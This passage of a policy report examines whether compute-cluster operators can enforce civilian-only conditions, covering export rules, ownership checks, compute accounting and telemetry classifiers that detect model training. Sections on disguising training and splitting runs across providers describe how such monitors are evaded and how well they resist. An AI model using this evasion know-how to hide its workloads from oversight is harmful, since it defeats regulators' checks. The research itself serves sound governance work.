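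The rule avoids NERSC's problem of undefined words because it refers to existing definitions of its military terms. Under those definitions, however, a military end user can be an army, an intelligence service or any organisation that works to support military end uses. To identify an organisation of the last kind, the operator has to find out what it does.

#### Data centres anywhere else

The second rule deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. It aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round export restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new term for AI. BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

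The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to restricted customers. A customer is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including on indirect ownership and control. If a centre takes on restricted customers after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

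A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The consortium would use about 23 H100s at a time if it spread its 50,000 hours over three months. A Chinese-owned start-up with the same allocation would be far below the threshold unless the data centre had many other customers of that kind.

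Congress had considered restricting remote access to chips directly. A bill introduced in July 2023 would have prohibited support for remote use of controlled chips by actors in China, and the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024 and a new version in January 2026. The November rule does not rely on such a law. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment. That act covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, so the rule regulates the renting of chips indirectly, by making their shipment depend on who will rent them. Morrison Foerster think some of the rule's claims about the legality of past data-centre deals are contestable.

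BIS justifies the rule on the grounds that models trained with this computing could support weapons development, espionage and disinformation. But the rule applies according to where a customer has its headquarters, not whether it intends any of these uses, because a data centre has some chance of finding out where the headquarters are. So a data centre needs a licence to serve a Chinese hospital group with a large enough order, but not to serve a defence contractor from a friendly country.

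The licence requirement has one exception based on use, for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent any number of chips for recommendations, but the data centre would need a licence if the retailer trained a general-purpose model on them. To apply the exception, the operator has to know what its customer is running, and ownership documents don't show that.

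### Megaspeed and the limits of looking up an owner

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and a large buyer of Nvidia chips, shows that questions about a company can remain unresolved for a long time even when governments investigate. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the case in a joint statement in November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

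Megaspeed is suspected of breaking export controls, possibly by diverting chips to China. The joint statement announces no charges against the company and refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Singapore's police found no offence but warned Huang and barred her from returning, according to the AI-generated summary at the top of The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). That summary may be unreliable, since it also says Nvidia asked for the sales records that, according to the official account, investigators requested from Nvidia.

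Megaspeed's ownership is a separate question from diversion. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) reported that corporate records connect the company to past Chinese state investment through a complex network of other companies. Past investment is not an offence and does not show who controls Megaspeed today. The American departments call the company Singaporean, while Johnson, writing on the day of their statement, called it Chinese. The difference matters greatly under the November rule, which treats a company with a Chinese ultimate parent as Chinese wherever it has its registered office.

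Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections and takes export law seriously. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance practices. If the firm finds every chip where it should be, that would be good evidence against smuggling, but it would not show who owns Megaspeed or who had been renting the chips.

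A US address does not guarantee that a company is American-owned, either. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) reported that two Nvidia customers in California have links to Chinese parent companies. One is among Nvidia's "preferred partners", and the other changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting requirements. A Californian company with a Chinese parent fits the wording of that exemption. An older control on companies with Chinese parents would still apply to it, but only if somebody discovers the parent.

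Two governments with powers to demand records and inspect premises have been looking into Megaspeed, one since 2024 and the other since 2025, and neither has published a conclusion about who owns it. EuroHPC JU, by contrast, promises start-ups a decision on its fast-lane scheme in four working days. Most start-ups are easier to check than Megaspeed, especially those with just two founders and a bank loan, but an applicant that wanted to hide its owner would have a good chance of doing so in a four-day review.

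### Objections to customer checks

Some critics object on privacy grounds. Egan and Heim reply that providers already know how much computing each customer uses, so counting it requires no new information from the customer. That is convincing for usage totals, but identity documents and ownership charts are new information, and stolen passport scans can do real harm. An academic operator can reduce the danger by letting universities check their own staff and confirm the result, as ACCESS does when it leaves vetting to project leaders. The operator then holds less personal data but has to trust someone else's check.

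Cost is a bigger problem for small operators, mainly because of false alarms. Suppose 10,000 people apply for time and ten of them are fronts for somebody else. A check that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the honest applicants would send about 108 people to closer review, 100 of them innocent. These figures are invented, but false alarms will outnumber detected fronts whenever fronts are rare. A threshold like Egan and Heim's reduces the number of reviews by exempting small users. Alternatively, an operator can sort applicants by type, so that university staff pass quickly and companies with foreign holding structures get the slow review. That would save most of the work, but it would treat some honest foreign start-ups worse than their competitors.

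Resellers also undermine checks, because the operator verifies the reseller and not the people who use the chips. The 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to run their own checks. The November 2026 rule covers "direct or indirect access", so a data centre cannot avoid the licence by serving a Chinese customer through a reseller, but it might not find out about that customer. For the European gigafactories, the obvious remedy would be a contract that obliges resellers to identify their customers.

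Developers can also avoid identity checks at US cloud providers by renting from a provider in a country that doesn't require them. This was a strong argument against the 2024 proposal, which applied to US providers and their resellers. It is weaker against rules tied to chips, because the November rule covers American chips wherever they are, including those inside foreign-made equipment. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. Developers could still use chips designed outside America or stay below the threshold. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads and operate as one. A company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of several unlinked sites without triggering the rule, although it would struggle to train a single model across them.

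A user's threat to leave is weaker at a subsidised cluster, because the user would lose free hours and have to pay market prices elsewhere. If a user with a forbidden purpose does leave, the operator has still kept its own machine within the rules, which is all it can require through a condition of access.

### Public clusters and commercial clouds

A public research cluster usually starts with far more information about its users than a commercial cloud has. The application names the researchers, who have employers, earlier publications and often a grant that another agency has already reviewed. It also describes the project, and experts may read that description. The user's university could lose its own access if a member of staff lies. At Empire AI, users come from a small group of member institutions, so a stranger cannot simply open an account.

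A commercial cloud provider may know little more about a small customer than a name, an email address and a payment card. It has no reason to ask for a research plan, and many businesses would refuse to give one to a company that might compete with them. But it can see where the money comes from, and a large provider can afford specialists in fraud and sanctions. A public cluster that charges nothing has no payment records, which are one of the best clues to who is behind an account.

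Public clusters' advantage in knowing their users is greatest for academics and smallest for companies. A start-up may be six months old, with no publications and investors unknown to the reviewers. The public programmes that now try to attract start-ups also promise quick decisions, which leaves little time to trace ownership through a chain of holding companies. An operator could still decide quickly on small grants but check ownership before approving larger ones, much as banks run extra checks on risky customers.

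Even a thorough check covers only the people named on the application. A doctoral student with a valid account can run jobs for an industrial partner who never logs in. INL's limits on where users may log in from would stop the partner from using the student's password abroad, but not from sending the student a dataset and receiving the weights by email.

### From a name to a purpose

A well-documented identity is enough to enforce some conditions, such as terms that exclude people under sanctions, citizens of certain countries or companies with foreign owners. The operator can refuse the application or close the account without asking what the user meant to do. The operator can still get the facts wrong, as Megaspeed's complicated ownership suggests, but investigators can eventually establish them.

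Knowing users' identities also lets the operator hold them to their promises. A user who falsely declares that a project is civilian, signing under a verified name and on behalf of a verified company, can lose future access or face a claim, while an anonymous user who makes the same false statement has much less to lose.

A condition about purpose needs a different kind of evidence. The consortium that trains a model for "civilian research only" would pass every step of a bank's check, because its members are who they claim to be and appear on no list. The defence contractor that later downloads the weights never opens an account, so no check at the cluster would find it. This is true even if the two agreed on the model in advance, unless the agreement left a trace in the consortium's ownership or funding.

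Suppose an ownership check reveals that a defence contractor holds 30% of a start-up in the consortium. The operator could reject the application on that basis if its rule excluded users with defence-industry owners, but not if the rule excluded military work, at least if it followed the European Commission's test, which lets defence institutes take part in civil research. The operator would have good reason to ask what the contractor expects from its investment, and would then have to judge the answer from the project's data, code and plans.

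## Can the operator tell how much computing is used and whether it is training a model?

An operator can work out fairly well how much computing a user has consumed, because it assigned the chips and logged the hours. In 2026, researchers used a chip's power draw and a few other readings to tell whether it was training a model, without seeing the user's code or data. They were right about 97% to 98% of the time. These methods could help enforce a cap on computing or a ban on training. They help much less with enforcing a rule like "civilian research only", especially on clusters such as the European AI Factories, which exist largely for training models.

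### Counting operations

Compute accounting needs four numbers. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) combines them in one formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the total number of operations, N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, and H is the peak speed of one chip. U is utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

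Suppose the consortium gets its 50,000 GPU-hours on H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and reaches 35% utilisation. N × L is simply the allocation converted into seconds, so the total is

50,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.35 ≈ 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

To estimate what model that much computing could train, developers use the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D. C is the number of operations used in training, P is the number of parameters (here meaning the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

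By this rule, the consortium could train a model with 7 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, which is large enough to be useful. The European Commission (2025) estimates that training one widely used language model, with 3.8 billion parameters, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, only slightly more than the consortium has.

The operator knows the number of chips, their peak speed and the hours used from its own records. Utilisation is harder to determine, and Heim and colleagues describe two methods. The operator can assume a typical value, which requires only billing data. Or it can measure activity from on-chip counters, memory traffic or power consumption, although power does not rise in strict proportion to the work done. Assuming 100% utilisation gives an upper limit, here 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which the user almost certainly stayed below.

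The total number of hours does not show how the user used them. The same 50,000 hours could go to one training run, twenty small ones, or running a finished model for customers. The total also does not match what the law counts. When the Commission assesses whether a model poses systemic risk, it counts the computing that contributed to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of training text and keeps ten, the computing for all 100 counts. Computing for safety tests and failed experiments does not count. An operator that logs only hours cannot tell which computing counts without the user's help.

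Accounting is more useful as a check on the application. Applicants for EuroHPC JU's 50,000-hour grants must clearly show what they need, according to Bayern Innovativ (2025), a Bavarian innovation agency. Suppose the consortium had proposed to train its 7-billion-parameter model on only 500 billion tokens. That should take about 17,000 hours, so if the consortium used all 50,000, the operator would have good reason to ask how it used the rest.

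Smaller discrepancies prove very little. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30%, which is 15,000 hours on a total of 50,000. A forbidden fine-tuning job that took 500 hours would fall well within that margin.

### What thresholds miss on a public cluster

The best-known American threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above that size until it was revoked. The consortium's run is about 1,600 times smaller. It would need about 80 million GPU-hours to reach the threshold at the same speed.

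Even the biggest industrial allocation that IT4I lists for the EuroHPC machines, 2.4 million GPU-hours, comes to only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP on the same assumptions. If H100s ran at 989 trillion FLOP per second without a pause, the total would be 8.5 × 10^24, still below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. A regulator watching for either threshold would have no reason to look at any user of that programme, unless the user combined the allocation with others.

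The EU also has a lower threshold. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose, with some exceptions, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The consortium's run falls below this threshold at 35% utilisation but would cross it at about 56%, so whether the model counts would depend on how well the engineers had tuned their software. The Commission's draft had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's note *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. At 35% utilisation, the consortium's run would have used about six times that amount.

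The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It accepts that a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks, and the consortium's language model could well be such a model.

Thresholds now miss some frontier models too. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released this year with less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms rather than more computing. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would cover more Claude models but is still 160 times the computing used in the consortium's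 run.

Fine-tuning a civilian model for military use may take less computing than any other step. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the consortium's model, a third is about 17,000 H100-hours. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to use less than a third. A defence contractor could therefore adapt the model to its needs without crossing any of these thresholds, and so could a consortium member doing the same work on the public cluster.

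An operator that wants to enforce a condition on purpose therefore can't use size to decide whom to check.

### Why training leaves a physical trace

If size doesn't help, the operator can look at the kind of work. An Nvidia data-centre chip continually reports how busy its processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, its power draw, temperature, and two clock speeds, and how much data it sends and receives. Operators need this telemetry to find faults. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers and learned that providers often collect this sort of information already.

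Training and inference look different because training involves more steps. In inference, the chip only runs data through the model to get an answer, which is called a forward pass. In a training step, the chip also starts with a forward pass, but then runs a backward pass to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and updates the weights.

The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training therefore needs about three times as much arithmetic and energy as inference for the same number of tokens, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026) in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They regard this as a physical constraint on hiding training, because the weights don't change without the extra work.

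However, the operator doesn't know how many tokens a chip has processed, so it can't label every power-hungry job as training. A chip that serves many customers at once may also draw a lot of power all day. The pattern over time is more revealing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that a chip's power draw dips during the weight update, which depends mainly on memory speed and so involves less arithmetic. When many chips train one model together, they also exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, while the cluster as a whole has little traffic with the internet.

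### Classification before 2026

Heim and colleagues sketched how a provider could turn such differences into a routine check for very large training runs:

1. The provider lists which of its hardware configurations are powerful enough to train a frontier model efficiently.
2. It collects telemetry from jobs of known types on each of those configurations.
3. It uses these examples to set technical limits for each type of job, or to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort jobs by type. It then tests the result.
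4. When a customer asks for one of the listed configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what the machines are for. It runs the classifier to check the answer and investigates doubtful cases.

There was still little evidence for the third step in 2024. Classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains published telemetry from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, had reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing ten model architectures, but this is a different task from separating training from inference.

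Heim and colleagues questioned how well such results would carry over to a working data centre. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware configurations and with more standardised software and data than real customers use. An error rate of 5% might also be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Their process also relies on scale to rule out most customers. A customer who rents tens of thousands of linked chips is probably training something large, and the provider can ignore nearly everyone else. To classify jobs as small as the consortium's, the operator of a public cluster would have to monitor almost all its users and rely much more on the classifier.

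### The experiments of 2026

#### Readings from the chip

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the readings that every recent Nvidia chip supplies are enough. They recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of the runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs.

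Their classifier is a random forest that combines the votes of 400 decision trees. Given 30 seconds of readings, it classified chips as training or not training with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training (its false-positive rate). Five seconds of readings gave almost the same accuracy.

The classifier made no mistakes on new, undisguised runs when its training data included the same GPU model. When trained on eight of the nine GPU models, it was also more than 99% accurate on the ninth. This partly addresses Heim and colleagues' concern about the narrow range of hardware, but the researchers ran all the jobs themselves, so the tests lacked the unusual programs that users of a public cluster write.

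Taking the readings also does not measurably slow the chip. Rahman and Tajdari compare this with a method that no operator could run continuously, because it uses much more detailed counters and makes a job take between 13 and 54 times as long.

The readings are only as reliable as the software that passes them on. Rahman and Tajdari consider a user who rents chips but does not control the operating system or the hardware. In that case, the operator takes the readings itself and needs to trust only its own systems and the chip's manufacturer. This is normal on an academic cluster, where users submit jobs to the operator's scheduler.

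A company that runs its own hardware could send an outside inspector false readings. To prevent this, the inspector would need chips that protect and sign their readings, along with proof that nobody has altered the monitoring software. The operator of a European gigafactory could face a similar problem if a cloud company leases part of the site and runs it independently, because the operator may then depend on readings that the cloud company controls.

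#### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 instead of using the chip's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings, or traces, measuring the current ten million times a second. The traces covered 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip.

Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on models it had not learned from. The result held when they kept only a small fraction of the measurements, so a real monitoring system could probably use slower and cheaper equipment.

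With this method, the inspector doesn't have to trust the company that runs the machine, but does have to trust the probe and whoever looks after it. The inspector also needs physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. The result comes from one chip, so it is unclear how well it would carry over to other hardware. An operator checking its own users has little reason to use the probe. It makes more sense for a government that suspects the operator, or for a gigafactory that doesn't trust a large tenant.

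#### Timed puzzles

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, made the more pessimistic assumption that an adversary might control both the computer and its GPU, so any reading could be false. They also had little trust in the protected areas that manufacturers build into chips, because researchers have repeatedly broken into them.

Monfared and colleagues' inspector sends the GPU a calculation and times the reply. The calculation includes a fresh random number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The inspector knows roughly how long the GPU should take and can check the answer with little computation. If the reply is late, the chip may be busy with something else. The researchers designed different calculations to occupy different parts of the chip, including the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. They also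 designed a separate test of whether data are in the GPU's own memory.

The inspector has to trust little apart from its own clock and random numbers, but it also learns less. The method shows roughly how busy a chip is, which helps with compute accounting. A late reply alone doesn't show whether the chip was training a model or rendering a film. The puzzles also use power and computing time. Monfared and colleagues present the measurements as rough indicators of use, not as proof.

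| Researchers | What they measured | Main result | Whom the inspector must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings a second from the chip | 98.2% accuracy on training versus other work | Whoever controls the system software, and the chip's manufacturer |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cables of one H200 | 97% accuracy on training, inference and non-AI work | Whoever installs and guards the probe |
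| Monfared and colleagues | Response times to set calculations | Signs of how busy a chip is | Almost nobody, but the evidence is weaker |

### How disguise affects detection

A user who knows about the monitoring may try to disguise training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retrained their classifier after each round. In the first round, when the classifier had never seen a disguise, it caught between 6% and 96% of the training, depending on the disguise.

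Retraining greatly improved the classifier, which then caught every disguise it had learned from and averaged 95.2% accuracy on unfamiliar ones. That average falls to 92.2% when it includes the hardest cases, in which the person hiding the training had studied the classifier. In those cases alone, the detection rate was between 43% and 87%. Training spread across several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. Those tests used at most eight chips, but they suggest the consortium would struggle to disguise its main run.

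Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings under four kinds of disguise. They tested their classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. An additional rule raised the result for the fourth to at least 98%, but they wrote that rule specifically to catch this disguise, so it may do less well against a new one.

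Disguising training also slows it, by between 28% and 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. At those rates, the consortium's 50,000 hours would do the work of about 36,000 hours at best and 15,000 at worst. Rahman and Tajdari argue that such losses would make hiding a frontier-scale run uneconomic, which seems right when the computing costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The argument is weaker for a small project on a subsidised cluster, because the user didn't pay for the wasted hours. A user who needs only 500 hours of forbidden fine-tuning could accept wasting several thousand.

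### Splitting a run between providers

A developer might also try to stay below a threshold by splitting the work among several accounts or companies, a tactic researchers call compute structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that providers could detect this if they cooperated.

The argument depends on several assumptions. One is that fewer than ten providers can handle frontier training. Another is that these providers verify their customers' identities, record how much computing each customer uses, and share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator. The last is that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because competitors will have moved on by then.

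Under the proposed scheme, each provider checks a job's total operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the connections between its machines. If any of the three is high, the provider marks the job as possible training. Software then adds up each customer's marked jobs. If the jobs ran one after another, their combined size and speed reveal the larger run. Jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data probably belong together, so the software adds them up as well. An inspector looks into any combination that exceeds the limits.

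Seferis and Fist can rely on a less precise classifier than Rahman and Tajdari's. They reason that a developer can add irrelevant activity to a job but cannot reduce the computing that the training requires, so a large run will still look large. With this approach, a provider will also flag many harmless jobs, such as running a popular chatbot for its users. They accept these false alarms because only a few companies can afford frontier-scale computing, and an inspector could visit them all.

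Seferis and Fist write that their method would fail if developers learned to train frontier models in separate parts that exchange almost no data. In experiments with small language models, researchers had already cut the necessary communication by a factor of about 500, but Seferis and Fist think the remaining traffic would be visible at frontier scale. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test the method on real customers' jobs.

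The scheme is of little use to the operator of a public cluster. Seferis and Fist suggest marking individual jobs from about 10^24 FLOP, well below the American threshold, so that the pieces of a divided run can be detected. The consortium's whole run uses one-sixteenth of that amount. Far more than ten providers also rent out enough chips for a run of this size, and many of them have no reason to share records.

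A body that allocates time on several machines can do a simpler version of this by itself. EuroHPC JU limits each application for its 50,000-hour grants to a single system. If it keeps one list of recipients for all its systems, it can see when the same company receives several grants. But this only enforces a limit on how much computing a company uses. A consortium that wanted to do military work in breach of its terms would not need to split the run, because the run's size would not attract attention.

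### False alarms

Some operators could make good use of a tool that detects model training. At Idaho National Laboratory, for example, a user approved to simulate materials needs new approval for anything else, so training a language model without it would break the rules. The main concern is how many innocent users the tool would flag.

Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are forbidden training, and that Rahman and Tajdari's error rates apply to whole jobs.

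| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Permitted work | 303 | 9,597 | 9,900 |

The operator would find nearly all the forbidden training, but three out of four alarms would be false. If each alarm took two hours to review, the 402 alarms would take one staff member about 20 working weeks. If there were only ten forbidden jobs, about 97% of the alarms would be false. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, more than 97% of alarms were correct, mainly because well over half of their runs were training, a much larger share than a real cluster that forbids training would have.

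The operator would catch fewer forbidden jobs if they were disguised. If all 100 forbidden jobs used a disguise that the classifier caught only 43% of the time, the operator would find 43 of them and still have 303 false alarms to review.

The operator can reduce false alarms by raising the confidence level at which the classifier reports a job, but it will then miss more training. It can also watch a job for longer than 30 seconds, which should remove errors due to chance but won't help with a simulation that resembles training from start to finish. A sensible operator would respond to an alarm by asking the user about the job, because suspending accounts automatically would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong.

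### When training is allowed

Detecting training reveals a breach only if the cluster's rules forbid training. The consortium asked for 50,000 hours to train a language model, so an alarm would only confirm that it was doing what it had promised.

Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 jobs on such a cluster are training, and 100 of these break a civilian-only rule because they are for a military customer. The classifier flags 98.9% of the training jobs, or about 5,835 of the 5,900 civilian ones and 99 of the 100 military ones. The military jobs make up 1.7% of the flagged training jobs, the same share as among all training jobs.

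A more accurate classifier would not help the operator tell military training from civilian training. Evidence can make a breach seem more likely only if it is more common when there is a breach than when there isn't. Military and civilian training both need forward passes, backward passes and weight updates, so they set off the detector equally often.

Finer measurements might reveal more than the type of job. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used physical signals to recover a model's architecture and weights, and even to reconstruct text that users had entered. An operator that did this would lose the main advantage of telemetry, which is that it leaves the user's code and data private, and asking to see them would be simpler and more honest.

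Even that much detail would not expose a secret agreement between the consortium and a defence contractor if the agreement did not change what ran on the chips.

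## Can the operator tell what a model is being trained for?

An operator cannot tell a civilian training run from a military one using hardware readings, so to learn the purpose it has to examine the code and data, or get proof of what they contain. This can work for a narrow project, such as one whose data includes 50,000 labelled photographs of tanks. The data for a general-purpose model reveals much less about its purpose, because a hospital and an army want many of the same abilities, and a developer would train a model for either on much the same text.

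### The argument from dual use

The pessimistic argument has four steps.

1. Purpose is not a physical property of a computation. It depends on what people intend and agree, and the chips perform the same operations either way.
2. Developers train a general-purpose model on broad data, which they choose to cover as many subjects as possible.
3. The same training run can therefore serve both permitted and forbidden ends.
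4. So an operator that knows everything about the run may still not know what it is for.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Shavit acknowledges that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two runs "at most differ in the code and data they use".

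The claim about physical properties is correct, but it doesn't rule out inferring purpose indirectly. In Shavit's comparison with uranium, the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if they run for longer and in a different configuration. Inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is, which indicates a government's intentions well enough to support a treaty. An operator could likewise infer what a model is being trained for from something measurable that correlates with it, but a general language model has no obvious equivalent of enrichment.

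The claim about broad data holds for pre-training but not for fine-tuning. The consortium needs about 1.5 trillion tokens to pre-train its 7-billion-parameter model, so it will take almost any text of decent quality. In contrast, one public fine-tuning dataset for teaching models to follow instructions has only about 52,000 examples.

The more general a model is, the more likely a single training run is to serve both civilian and military purposes. A model trained only to recognise tanks has some civilian uses, but an operator would quickly guess that its main use is military.

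The conclusion is true of the run itself, since a secret agreement with a defence contractor need not change anything on the cluster. But an operator can also ask who pays for the project, who will receive the weights, and which tests the developers use to judge their progress. The tests may be the most informative, since developers usually measure what they care about. A file of questions about choosing targets from drone reports would reveal more about the project's purpose than the 1.5 trillion tokens of training text. The European Commission judges whether research is civil by the project's objective, so it also has to rely on this kind of evidence.

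### When the data or code give the purpose away

An operator can enforce a ban on specific material without knowing the user's purpose. NERSC, for example, does not allow classified military information or export-controlled codes and data on its machines, so the presence of such a file is already a breach. Simulation codes for nuclear weapons have so few civilian uses that finding one would largely reveal the user's purpose. However, a user can disguise these materials by renaming a program or removing the markings from a document.

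Executive Order 14110 had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as Heim and colleagues point out. An operator can easily recognise DNA data, since they consist of long strings of four letters that a simple program can distinguish from ordinary text. It is harder to infer the purpose of the training, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme might both use the genomes of dangerous viruses. An operator who finds such genomes therefore has good reason to ask the customer about the work, but little reason to close the account on that evidence alone.

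An inspector has the best chance of detecting fine-tuning when the material is narrowly military. Suppose the consortium fine-tunes its model on 52,000 examples, and a tenth of them are about military targeting. A staff member who reads 100 examples at random will almost certainly see at least one about targeting, since the chance of missing them all is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

The same material is much harder to find in pre-training data. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the consortium's dataset contains 1.5 billion documents. If 10,000 of them were military manuals, staff would have to read about 450,000 randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of finding one. Software could scan the whole dataset, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, it would produce 1.5 million false alarms.

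The operator would also have to decide what counts as military. Any broad collection of text includes histories of the Second World War, news from Ukraine and patents for radar. A scanner that flagged these would flag the training data of every general language model. The operator could more sensibly compare the share of military text with the share in ordinary datasets, and ask the user about it if it is much higher. Even so, a contractor that wants a model for summarising reports may not need any military text in pre-training, and can add its own later.

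*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "detailed workload verification" for checks on the particular data, code or model in a job, such as checking a dataset for material relevant to building weapons. It lists reliable dataset checks on large clusters as an open research question. One reason is that developers often split a large model by layers across many chips. Only the chips with the first layers receive the text, and the others receive numbers computed by earlier layers, so a monitor on a randomly chosen chip may never receive the text.

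### What happened when Moonshot removed hacking data

An operator could also restrict the training data rather than the purpose of training, for example by forbidding material on cyberattacks. An experiment from October 2026 gives some idea of how well that would work.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, was preparing to publish the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro and did not want it to be better at hacking than models already freely available. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. It traced the improvement to security content in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Moonshot removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained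 with the security material left in.

The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. It passed if it ran code of its choosing on the target within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores alongside those of the previous model, Kimi K3.

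| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts reversed about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. They also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but that would not much hinder an attacker who can try another flaw.

So a developer could obey a ban on cyberattack material and still produce a model that is very good at hacking, probably because finding flaws in programs takes the same skills as writing and repairing them. Removing a general language model's military usefulness is probably at least as hard, since so much military work is ordinary office work. The experiment also shows why an inspector should be careful about inferring a developer's intent from a dataset. Moonshot's training data contained security material, but according to Maier, nobody had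 set out to train the model to hack.

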